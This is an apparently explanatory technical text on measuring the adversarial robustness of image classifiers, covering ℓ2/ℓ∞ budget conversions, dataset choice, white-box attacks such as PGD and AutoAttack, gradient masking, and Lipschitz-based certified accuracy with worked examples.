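For an image with d values, the ℓ2 norm of a change equals its ℓ∞ norm if only one value changes, and is √d times as large if every value changes by the same amount. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so √d is about 55.4 and an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm of up to 55.4 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. A network needs a certified ℓ2 radius of that size to guarantee robustness at 8/255 in ℓ∞. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this requires a margin of about 2.46, compared with 0.20 at the ℓ2 budget of 36/255.

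Conversely, a certified ℓ2 radius of 36/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 36/55.4 = 0.65 levels. The largest commonly used ℓ2 budget, 108/255, gives 1.95 levels, slightly less than the smaller ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

The same division shows how the ℓ2 budgets compare across image sizes.

| Dataset and ℓ2 budget | Values per image | Guaranteed ℓ∞ change, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
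| MNIST, 1.58 | 784 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 3,072 | 0.65 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 12,288 | 0.32 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | 150,528 | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 150,528 | 0.66 |

These are worst-case conversions, and a particular network may withstand much larger ℓ∞ changes.

### Pixel scaling, normalisation and image size

The value of ε also depends on the units of the input. Rescaling pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 divides every change by 255, so a budget of 36 becomes 36/255. The same rescaling multiplies the Lipschitz constant by 255, so a network whose scores change by at most 1/255 per unit on the 0–255 scale has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on the 0–1 scale. Some programs use a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every change relative to the 0–1 scale, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 becomes 0.6.

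Many training programs also normalise the pixels by subtracting the average value and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread. Subtracting the average doesn't change distances, but dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10, multiplies every distance by about 4.

Suppose a network is 1-Lipschitz with respect to normalised inputs and its margin at a picture is 0.30. The formula margin/(√2 × L) gives a radius of 0.212 in normalised units. In pixel values the radius is 0.212/4 = 0.053, well below the budget of 36/255, or about 0.141. A tester who overlooked the conversion would wrongly count the picture as robust at that budget. Treating normalisation as the network's first layer, with a Lipschitz constant of 4, and including it in the bound avoids this error. If the three colour channels have different standard deviations, the smallest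 one determines the constant.

Image size has a similar effect in the ℓ2 norm. Copying each pixel into a 2-by-2 block doubles the ℓ2 length of any change but leaves its ℓ∞ size the same. Enlarging CIFAR-10 pictures this way from 32 to 224 pixels per side multiplies all ℓ2 distances between them by 7, so an ε of 36/255 on the enlarged pictures is equivalent to about 5/255 on the originals. Real ImageNet photographs contain fine detail that enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures lack, so the factor of 7 is only a guide. Still, the same ε is a smaller change on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, at least relative to the distances between pictures. If a program resizes images before classifying them, testers need to know whether ε applies before or after resizing.

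### What small and easy datasets can show

Almost any reasonable network does well on MNIST. In Neacșu's tests, a convolutional ABBA network and an ordinary convolutional network differed in clean accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, or two test images, which is too small a gap to show which design is better.

*Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* compared networks of different depths and widths on MNIST at an ℓ2 budget of 1. It certified robustness with interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values each unit can take when the input changes. The networks had similar clean accuracy, but their certified accuracy and Lipschitz constants varied widely. Networks whose initial weights had a larger spread also ended up with larger Lipschitz constants and were less robust. MNIST is useful for this comparison because clean accuracy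 is high, so ordinary mistakes explain very little of the difference in certified accuracy.

Small images also make it practical to check whether a Lipschitz bound is tight. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) presents MNIST tests of equilibrium networks, whose internal values solve an equation instead of passing through a fixed number of layers. A local search for the most damaging change gave a lower bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, and these lower bounds were quite close to the theoretical upper bounds. Limiting the Lipschitz constant also reduced the error on unmodified images, compared with equilibrium networks that had no chosen limit. The limit helped prevent overfitting, which is learning peculiarities of the training images that don't carry over to new ones.

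Small datasets also make training fast enough to repeat with many target bounds, which is how researchers measure how much performance drops as the bound tightens. The exact projection for non-negative networks is slow, so many of these experiments would be infeasible on a large dataset.

The main objection to MNIST is that success on it can depend on features that photographs lack. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white. Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before classification would undo any change smaller than 0.5 to a pure black or white pixel, so it would prevent nearly all the damage possible at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The same step would ruin most colour photographs. If a network learns something similar to rounding, which it can, its robustness on MNIST is weak evidence of its robustness elsewhere.

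Fashion-MNIST has the same format and size as MNIST but is harder. Ordinary networks in Neacșu's tests reached about 90% accuracy on it, partly because shirts, coats and pullovers look alike at 28 by 28 pixels. It is therefore a better test of whether non-negative weights reduce accuracy. SVHN contains digits, like MNIST, but its images also have colour, blur, uneven lighting and parts of neighbouring digits. Neither dataset shows whether a method works on large images or with hundreds of classes.

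### The effect of the number of classes

With two classes, a network needs only one score, f(x), whose sign gives the class. The certified radius is then |f(x)|/L, as Hu and colleagues set out. In *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020) designed their 1-Lipschitz training method for two classes, then extended it to several. Neacșu compared ABBA networks with this method under the name Deel-Lip, so the CelebA task is close to the one the method was designed for.

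Each additional class adds a score that the correct class has to beat by a sufficient margin. If we delete some classes from a fixed network, along with their test images, the margins of the remaining correctly classified images can only grow or stay the same, and some errors disappear because the wrongly predicted class is gone. Accuracy and certified accuracy on the remaining images therefore cannot fall.

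Hu and colleagues trained the same one-billion-parameter LipNeXt design on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on a random selection of 400. At an ℓ2 budget of 1, certified accuracy was 21.1% with 1,000 classes and 30.0% with 400, even though the smaller task had fewer training images, which would normally lower accuracy. A score on a subset of classes therefore can't be used in place of a score on the full dataset, even with the same photographs and network design.

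### Underfitting, overfitting and doubtful labels

A network underfits when it fails to learn even its training images well. Hu and colleagues describe this as a common weakness of Lipschitz-based methods, already visible on CIFAR-100 and more severe on ImageNet. The problem would not show up on MNIST, since a fairly simple function can separate its digits. CIFAR-100 is a useful check because its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's, but it has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many training images per class.

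*Pay attention to your loss* shows that a Lipschitz limit does not restrict the decision boundary, so poor scores on these datasets don't prove that the limit makes high accuracy impossible. Training still has to find a good boundary and keep useful margins around the images. ImageNet tests whether it can do both, but a failure there could come from the layers, the loss, the size of the network or too little computation.

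Larger networks can be less robust on CIFAR-10. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times larger, its clean accuracy rose by 3.5 points, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 fell by 2.6 points. They attribute this kind of decline to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes less robust on new images because the training set is too small. Adding training images generated by a diffusion model improved the results. CIFAR-10 scores from networks trained with and without such images are therefore not directly comparable, even though the 10,000 test images are the same.

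Methods can also rank differently on different datasets. AOL had the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 among the methods that Hu and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10 without added images, but it trailed both SLL and LipNeXt on CIFAR-100. A claim that one type of layer is generally better should therefore rest on results from more than one dataset.

Wrong or ambiguous labels limit what any of these tests can show. If 3% of test labels were wrong, a classifier that always gave the true class would score 97%. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects but have only one official label, so some answers counted as errors are reasonable. MNIST has fewer doubtful cases, but the best networks make so few mistakes there that a few bad labels can determine how they rank.

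Label noise is a particular problem for certification. Suppose two nearly identical pictures are a distance D apart and have different labels. If the budget is D/2 or more, the picture halfway between them is within budget of both. A classifier can give that picture only one class, so no network can be correct and robust at both originals. Training on such a pair pulls the decision boundary into the narrow space between them, where a network with a small Lipschitz constant can have only small margins.

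## How is a white-box attack run?

After the tester chooses a dataset, a norm and a budget ε, a white-box attack uses the network's gradients to search near each test image for an image that the network misclassifies. A fixed-budget attack searches for any misclassified image within distance ε of the original, while a minimum-norm attack searches for the closest one at any distance.

A fixed-budget attack shows whether each image survives at one ε. If an image survives at ε = 36/255, the tester needs another run to check 72/255. A minimum-norm attack gives a distance d for each image, with d = 0 if the network already gets the unmodified image wrong. Accuracy under attack at any ε is the share of images with d greater than ε. Suppose the distances for five images are 0, 0.08, 0.12, 0.30 and 0.55. One run then gives a clean accuracy of 80%, an accuracy of 40% at ε = 36/255 (0.141) and an accuracy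 of 20% at ε = 108/255 (0.424).

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compares attack programs and ranks attacks by the whole curve of accuracy against ε. It includes fixed-budget attacks by searching for the smallest ε at which each one succeeds. Both kinds of attack can miss errors, so d is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error.

### A linear example

Near any one image, a network's scores are roughly linear functions of the pixel values. Most attacks solve the problem for this linear approximation, take a step, and repeat.

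Take an input with two values and a classifier with two classes, "cat" and "dog". Let the cat score minus the dog score be

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5.

At x = (0.5, 0.5), the difference s is 1, so the network predicts "cat" with a margin of 1. To change the prediction, the attacker has to lower s by more than 1.

In the ℓ2 norm, the best direction is opposite to the weight vector (3, 4). This vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so s falls by 5 for every unit of distance, and the boundary between the classes is 1/5 = 0.2 away. The attacker reaches it by changing the input by (−0.12, −0.16). In the ℓ∞ norm, only the larger of the two changes counts, so the attacker lowers both values by the same amount. Each unit then lowers s by 3 + 4 = 7, and the boundary is 1/7 ≈ 0.143 away. The scores tie at these distances, and moving any further in the same direction makes the prediction "dog".

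The Lipschitz constant of s in the ℓ2 norm is also 5, so the certified radius for two classes, |s|/L, is 0.2. No error is closer than 0.2, and the attack finds errors just beyond that distance. In a deep network the slope varies from place to place, so the certified radius is usually smaller than the distance at which an attack finds an error. Brau and colleagues describe two-class networks that avoid this gap. If the score difference is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 in a region containing the boundary, the score difference near the boundary equals the distance to it.

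### FGSM and PGD

A fixed-budget attack needs a loss L(x, y), a number that rises as the network comes closer to misclassifying image x, whose true class is y. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the true class.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, takes one step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

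The gradient ∇L has one entry per pixel value, and FGSM raises or lowers each value by ε according to the sign of its entry. The ℓ2 version moves a distance ε along the gradient, x′ = x + ε · ∇L/‖∇L‖₂. Both versions then clip the result to the 0–1 range. In the linear example, FGSM with ε = 0.15 lowers s by 1.05 and succeeds, while at ε = 0.14 it lowers s by 0.98 and fails. No attack with the same ε could lower s further, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so a single long step can fail where a better attack would succeed.

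Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The update, as Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) write it in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, is

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · g),

where α is the step size and g is sign(∇L) for the ℓ∞ norm or ∇L/‖∇L‖₂ for ℓ2. The projection, Proj, brings the picture back within the budget. For ℓ∞ it clips each value to within ε of the original. For ℓ2 it multiplies the total change by ε/‖x′ − x‖₂ if the change is longer than ε. Attack programs also clip the pixels to the 0–1 range.

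Suppose PGD starts at the image in the linear example, with ℓ2 steps of 0.05 and a budget of 0.22. Four steps reach the boundary. The fifth would take the total change to 0.25, so the projection shortens it to 0.22. There, s = 1 − 5 × 0.22 = −0.1, so the attack succeeds. With a budget of 0.19, the projection keeps s at 0.05 or above, so the attack fails however many steps it takes.

The step size and the number of steps must be chosen together. N steps of size α move the image at most Nα, so ten steps of 0.01 from the original image can't reach the limit of a 0.141 budget. Steps that are too long jump back and forth across the permitted region. PGD can also get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point but the prediction is still correct. Testers therefore run it several times from random starting points within the budget, and count the network as failing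 on that image if any run finds an error.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size during the attack instead of keeping it fixed. Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. After each halving, it resumes from the best image found so far. Each update also keeps part of the previous movement (momentum).

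On 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best version of fixed-step PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy loss and 50.4% with a margin-based loss. Auto-PGD left 54.0% and 49.5%. Switching to the margin-based loss therefore lowered accuracy by more than four points, while switching to Auto-PGD lowered it by about one. On networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

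### Attacks that look for the nearest error

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, applies the linear calculation repeatedly. For each rival class k, let sₖ be the true class's score minus the rival's and wₖ the gradient of sₖ. The estimated ℓ2 distance to that rival is sₖ/‖wₖ‖₂. DeepFool picks the rival with the smallest estimate and moves the picture to the estimated boundary:

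x ← x − sₖ · wₖ/‖wₖ‖₂².

In the linear example, the step is −1 × (3, 4)/25 = (−0.12, −0.16), which lands exactly on the decision boundary. In a deep network the linear estimate is inexact, so DeepFool repeats the step until the class changes. It then stops, even if a misclassified point lies closer to the original image in another direction.

The Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, from 2017, keeps improving after it has found an error. It maximises

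L(x′, y) − λ · ‖x′ − x‖,

where λ sets the price of distance. A common choice for L is the highest rival score minus the true class's score, capped at zero so that the attack gains nothing from a more confident error. In the linear example, this loss rises by 5 per unit of ℓ2 distance. With λ = 6 the distance costs more than the progress is worth, and the picture stays where it is; with λ = 4 it moves to the boundary. A binary search over λ looks for the smallest change that still causes an error. The search is slow: Cinà and colleagues found that most C&W programs default to 10,000 steps per run, with several runs to set the price.

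DDN, short for decoupled direction and norm, avoids the search for λ by adjusting the distance at every step. Rony and colleagues introduced it in 2019 for the ℓ2 norm. Its updates are

δ ← δ + α · ∇L/‖∇L‖₂,
ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the current picture is already an error, otherwise (1 + γ)ε,
x′ = x + ε · δ/‖δ‖₂,

where γ is a small number such as 0.05. The gradient determines only the direction of the change, and the success or failure of the current picture determines its length. The pictures soon move back and forth across the boundary while the direction improves, and DDN keeps the closest error.

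The fast minimum-norm (FMN) attack extends this approach to other norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it as alternating between moving the picture towards an error within the current ε and lowering ε while the picture is misclassified. FMN starts with no limit on ε, so the budget doesn't restrict its early steps. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced FMN, claims that it matches earlier attacks for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ and finds consistently smaller changes than they do for other norms.

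### AutoAttack

Any single attack can fail badly on some networks, so Croce and Hein combined four into AutoAttack, with settings that stay the same for every network:

| Component | How it searches | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Raises the loss within the budget | 100 steps, no random restarts |
| Auto-PGD with a targeted loss | Tries to produce one chosen wrong class at a time | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes |
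| Targeted FAB | Looks for the nearest error by approximating the boundary as linear | 100 steps for each of 9 target classes |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and uses only the scores, not gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four AutoAttack attacks fail. The targeted attacks use the nine highest-scoring wrong classes as targets, which covers every wrong class on a ten-class dataset.

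The targeted loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR; "logits" are the scores before the softmax). For a true class y and a target class t it is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − ½(z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)),

where z_y and z_t are the scores of those classes and z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest score. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged. The formula needs at least four classes, so it can't be used on the three-class RPS task or the two-class CelebA task in Neacșu's tests of ABBA networks. An untargeted version needs three. For two classes, testers can use the plain score difference instead.

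Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the other, it was 0.03 points higher. The table gives the results for four CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. Madry and colleagues trained one on adversarial examples. Xiao and colleagues built one that keeps only the k largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. The others are by Atzmon and colleagues and by Pang and colleagues.

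| Accuracy (%) | Madry | Atzmon | Pang | Xiao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.1 | 81.3 | 93.5 | 79.3 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 44.8 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 40.0 |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 44.3 | 41.2 | 0.0 | 32.3 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.8 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 79.3 |
| Square Attack | 53.1 | 48.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| All four combined | 44.0 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Reported in the original paper | 47.0 | 43.2 | 31.4 | 52.4 |

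The three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other on Madry's network. On Pang's network, testing with cross-entropy alone would have given an accuracy of 89.5%, even though the network has no robustness at this budget.

### Gradient masking

A network masks its gradients when an attack that follows them misses errors that exist. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification. Most tiny changes then leave the output the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD never moves from its starting point. The network would appear perfectly robust even on a picture full of grey pixels at 0.49, which would round to white instead of black if raised by 0.02.

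In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-attacked nine uncertified defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some of the seven used operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding. Others added randomness or ran such long chains of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. For operations without a useful derivative, the re-attack computed the prediction with the original operation and the gradient with a smooth substitute. For random defences, it averaged the gradient over many random draws. Six of the seven fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy within their own threat models, and the seventh kept 55%. Of the two defences without masking, the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues kept 47% and a variant of it kept 15%.

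By 2020, researchers nearly always tested new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defence in question. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen such defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them. They needed no new techniques. Their attacks stayed as close as possible to ordinary gradient descent with a suitable loss, and were simpler than those in the original papers. However, no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. Croce and Hein likewise recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

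Xiao's network, one of the thirteen, shows how gradient masking affects test results. It keeps only the k largest values, so its scores jump after tiny changes to the input, which destroys the information in the gradient. FAB found no errors on it, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, found more than either version of Auto-PGD.

These results show why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. For most of the re-tested defences, the earlier attack failed because its search was inadequate. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them.

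### Scores, activations and gradients in Lipschitz-controlled networks

Although rescaling a network's scores leaves its certified radii unchanged, it can change the result of a cross-entropy attack. The gradient of cross-entropy is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. With two classes and a margin of 20, the wrong class has a probability of about two in a billion. Single-precision computer arithmetic then rounds p_y to exactly 1, and the first term disappears. At a margin of 110 the second term rounds to zero as well, and the attack has no direction to follow. Making each step the same length doesn't help once the gradient is exactly zero.

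With the scores of Atzmon's network at their original scale, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy found few errors. Croce and Hein divided the scores by a constant, which left every prediction unchanged but made the same attack much more effective.

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 tend to have the opposite problem, since their margins are small. Suppose the true class scores 0.34 higher than each of nine other classes, which is the margin in Brau and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example. The softmax gives the true class a probability of 13.5% and each of the others 9.6%. The cross-entropy gradient then pushes towards all nine about equally, although the attacker needs to reach only the easiest one. Some training losses for these networks divide the scores by an adjustable temperature, so a tester who reuses the training loss in the attack also reuses a scale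 chosen for training.

A margin loss, the highest rival score minus the true class's score, avoids both problems. Its gradient always points towards the current runner-up, and rescaling the scores changes only the gradient's length, which PGD ignores. Extreme scaling could still cause rounding errors, but the DLR loss removes that risk too by dividing the margin by another score difference. In AttackBench's ImageNet tests in the ℓ2 norm, a version of Auto-PGD that used cross-entropy by default scored 36.2% on a measure of attack quality, where 100% means matching the best known result on every image. Another version, which used DLR, scored 95.9%.

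Activation functions can also hide gradients. An ABBA network may use tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0, about 0.01 at 3, and so small at 10 that single-precision arithmetic may round it to zero. If many units are in this flat range, the gradient at the image gives little information about what a larger change to the image would do. A small Lipschitz bound doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how steep the network can be.

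Orthogonal layers keep the gradient from shrinking. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by Wᵀ at each layer, which preserves its length if W is orthogonal. GroupSort also preserves its length. If each of 20 layers halved the gradient instead, less than a millionth of it would reach the input. So when an attack fails on a network made of orthogonal layers and GroupSort, vanishing gradients are unlikely to be the reason. The attack can still get stuck at a local maximum, since a gradient of full length may not point towards the nearest error.

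### How attacks compare

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, allowing each implementation at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For each image, they took the smallest successful change that any attack found. An attack's score depends on how close its curve of accuracy against ε is to the curve from these smallest changes.

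On CIFAR-10 in the ℓ2 norm, DDN and Auto-PGD tied for the top score at 92.9%, and FMN scored 90.8%. In the ℓ∞ norm, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD led with 97.6% and 97.5%. The weakest implementations of FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, scored 37.9% in ℓ2 and 62.9% in ℓ∞, and the weakest of DeepFool scored 32.3% and 46.8%. A paper that tests a network only with FGSM and DeepFool can therefore greatly overstate its robustness. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary of the same tests, again lists DDN and Auto-PGD among the few attacks that consistently do best.

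No attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several. The attacks might rank differently on the networks discussed here, because only one of the five CIFAR-10 networks used a certified defence.

An attack's strength depends on its implementation as well as its algorithm. In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original version and 26% in ART, a widely used library. Extra restarts usually strengthen an attack, but ART's version made five random starts instead of one and used up its fixed number of passes before trying smaller budgets.

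### Checks on an attack

If an attack keeps the best picture it has found, continuing the same run for more steps can only lower the network's accuracy or leave it unchanged. Testers can therefore increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Qian and Wegman (2018) did this in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks*, using the C&W attack on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 3. They compared the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues with their own, in which each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

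| Maximum steps | Adversarially trained network | Lipschitz-controlled network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 1,000 | 51.5% | 20.3% |
| 10,000 | 16.0% | 20.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 20.1% |

A test that stopped at 1,000 steps would have put the adversarially trained network 31 points ahead, but by 10,000 steps it was behind. The comparison disadvantages that network, because Madry and colleagues had trained it against ℓ∞ changes. Qian and Wegman attribute their network's stable 20.1% to its guarantee, but the guarantee can't account for all of it, because the average margin of 2.8 guarantees an average radius of only 1.4 in their design, less than half the budget. The level figures show that this attack had stopped improving, but a different attack might find more errors.

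Restarts can make an attack slightly stronger even when the total number of steps is the same. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, ten runs of 1,000 steps reduced accuracy to 8.7%, while one run of 10,000 steps reduced it to 9.0%.

Accuracy should also fall to zero at a large enough ε. With an ℓ∞ budget of 1, or an ℓ2 budget of √d for an image with d pixel values, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so every network that predicts at least two different classes must fail on every image. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. Higher accuracy in either case means the attack isn't working properly.

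*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists other signs of masking: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, or random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses. Researchers who proposed later defences often treated passing these checks as proof that their gradients were sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list doesn't cover every form of masking and so can't be conclusive.

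Robustness figures for MNIST that rest only on PGD are likely to be somewhat too high. In Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ tests at a budget of 0.3, Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient-based attack on all nine MNIST networks. Even on the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.6% for Auto-PGD.

Readers can judge an attack only if the paper states the norm, ε, loss, step size, number of steps, number of restarts and software library. The paper also has to give the number of test images, because attacks are slow and many papers use only a sample. If accuracy under attack is 60% on 1,000 randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1 point on 10,000 images. A two-point difference between networks tested on separate samples of 1,000 images could easily be due to chance.

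## How is certified accuracy computed, and can a certificate be wrong?

To compute certified accuracy, a tester first calculates the network's Lipschitz bound L. This is done only once, because L depends on the weights and not on the images. The tester then runs every test image through the network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a margin greater than √2 × L × ε.

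The table applies the procedure to five invented images and a network with L = 1. The margin must exceed 0.200 at ε = 36/255 and 0.599 at ε = 108/255.

| True class | Predicted class | Margin | Counts at 36/255 | Counts at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| Ship | Ship | 0.62 | Yes | Yes |
| Truck | Truck | 0.45 | Yes | No |
| Bird | Bird | 0.15 | No | No |
| Dog | Cat | 0.70 | No | No |

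Clean accuracy is 80%, and certified accuracy is 60% at the smaller budget and 40% at the larger one. The dog image has a large enough margin at both budgets, but it doesn't count towards certified accuracy because its prediction is stable but wrong. Including it would raise certified accuracy to 80% and 60%.

Some papers report this second figure, the share of images with a certificate whether or not the prediction is correct. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) call it "robustness" and call certified accuracy "verified robust accuracy". For a CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 budget of 0.141, robustness was 46.12% and verified robust accuracy was 35.95%, so mistaking the first for the second would overstate certified accuracy by about ten percentage points.

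Certified accuracy depends on the network's margins as well as its proved Lipschitz bound. Suppose two networks both have L = 1 and a clean accuracy of 80%. If every correctly classified image has a margin of 0.5 in one network and 0.1 in the other, their certified accuracies at 36/255 are 80% and 0%. Some papers report only the bound, clean accuracy and attack results. For Neacșu's gesture-recognition network, for example, the accuracy and the Lipschitz bound don't show how many predictions have a certificate at a given ε. Anyone with the trained weights and the test data can compute that number.

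### A separate bound for each pair of classes

The formula with √2 × L uses the same bound for every pair of classes. Tobler and colleagues instead calculate how fast the difference between two particular scores can change. For a network of m layers, their bound for classes i and j is

Lᵢⱼ = ‖Wₘ₋₁‖ × … × ‖W₁‖ × ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂,

where wᵢ is the row of the last weight matrix that produces the score of class i. The network is robust at ε if the predicted class i leads every other class j by more than Lᵢⱼ × ε.

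This bound is at most √2 times the product of all the norms. The difference between two rows of Wₘ equals the transpose of Wₘ times a vector with one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the difference has length at most √2 × ‖Wₘ‖.

Suppose the layers before the last have a combined bound of 1, and the last layer's rows are (1, 0) for "cat", (0.8, 0.6) for "dog" and (−1, 0) for "truck". The spectral norm of the last layer is 1.65. If "cat" leads "dog" by 0.30 and "truck" by 0.90, the general formula gives a radius of 0.30/(√2 × 1.65) = 0.13. The separate bounds are 0.63 for cat and dog and 2 for cat and truck, which give radii of 0.47 and 0.45. The certified radius is the smaller of these, 0.45, which is more than three times the radius from the general formula. "Truck" limits the radius even though "dog" scores higher than "truck", so the tester has to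 check every rival class, not just the runner-up.

The gain comes from classes whose rows in the last layer are similar. If all the rows are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, the difference between any two has length √2 and the two methods give the same result.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, as long as both tests are sound. The gap between the two may come from a loose Lipschitz bound, a weak attack or both, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

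Two networks trained with the GloRo method of Leino and colleagues had very different gaps. Both were dense ReLU networks, in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The percentages are shares of predictions that stayed the same, whether right or wrong.

On MNIST, at an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of predictions, while FGSM, PGD and an attack with momentum left 97.46% unchanged, a gap of 1.72 points. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) certified 46.12% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.141. PGD and Auto-PGD, each with 100 steps and five restarts, left 66.58% unchanged. This gap of 20.5 points is about twice the gap for the GloRo Net that Leino and colleagues attacked at almost the same budget.

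A tester can try to narrow the gap from either side. On the CIFAR-10 network, PGD changed 3,148 predictions. Auto-PGD, a stronger attack, changed all of those and 194 more, which narrowed the gap by less than two percentage points. Murray takes the large remaining gap as a sign that the Lipschitz bound is loose. That is plausible, but both attacks follow gradients and could miss the same errors.

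Some further evidence comes from DeepPoly, a general-purpose verifier that bounds each unit's value with linear expressions in the units before it. On the same CIFAR-10 network, it gave a certified accuracy of 41.26%, compared with 35.95% for the Lipschitz certificate. However, Murray had to run it on an ℓ∞ cube that fits inside the ℓ2 ball, which is an easier task, so some of the difference may come from the smaller set of changes. On Fashion-MNIST, DeepPoly reached only 49.43% despite this advantage, while the Lipschitz certificate reached 79.54%, so a more elaborate verifier doesn't always prove more about a network trained for Lipschitz certificates.

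If accuracy under attack is lower than certified accuracy on the same images and at the same ε, there is an error, which may be in the certificate or in the attack. For example, the attack program may measure distances after normalising the pixels, or rounding may take a change slightly over the budget. Murray guarded against the rounding problem by attacking at 0.99999 times the budget and then calculating each distance exactly.

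Overall percentages can hide such faults. Suppose a test certifies 60 of 100 images and an attack leaves 70 correctly classified. The totals look consistent, but ten of the 30 images misclassified under attack could be among the 60 certified. Testers should therefore compare the results image by image. One confirmed adversarial example inside a certified radius disproves that certificate, because a Lipschitz certificate allows no exceptions. Leino and colleagues point out that certificates based on random noise, by contrast, typically allow a failure rate of about 0.1%.

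### Estimating the spectral norm from below or above

Underestimating the Lipschitz bound makes the certified radius too large. Power iteration, a common way to estimate the spectral norm of a matrix M, has this problem. It starts with a random vector v, multiplies it repeatedly by MᵀM, and uses ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ as the estimate. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is too low until v reaches that direction, which may never happen if v starts exactly perpendicular to it.

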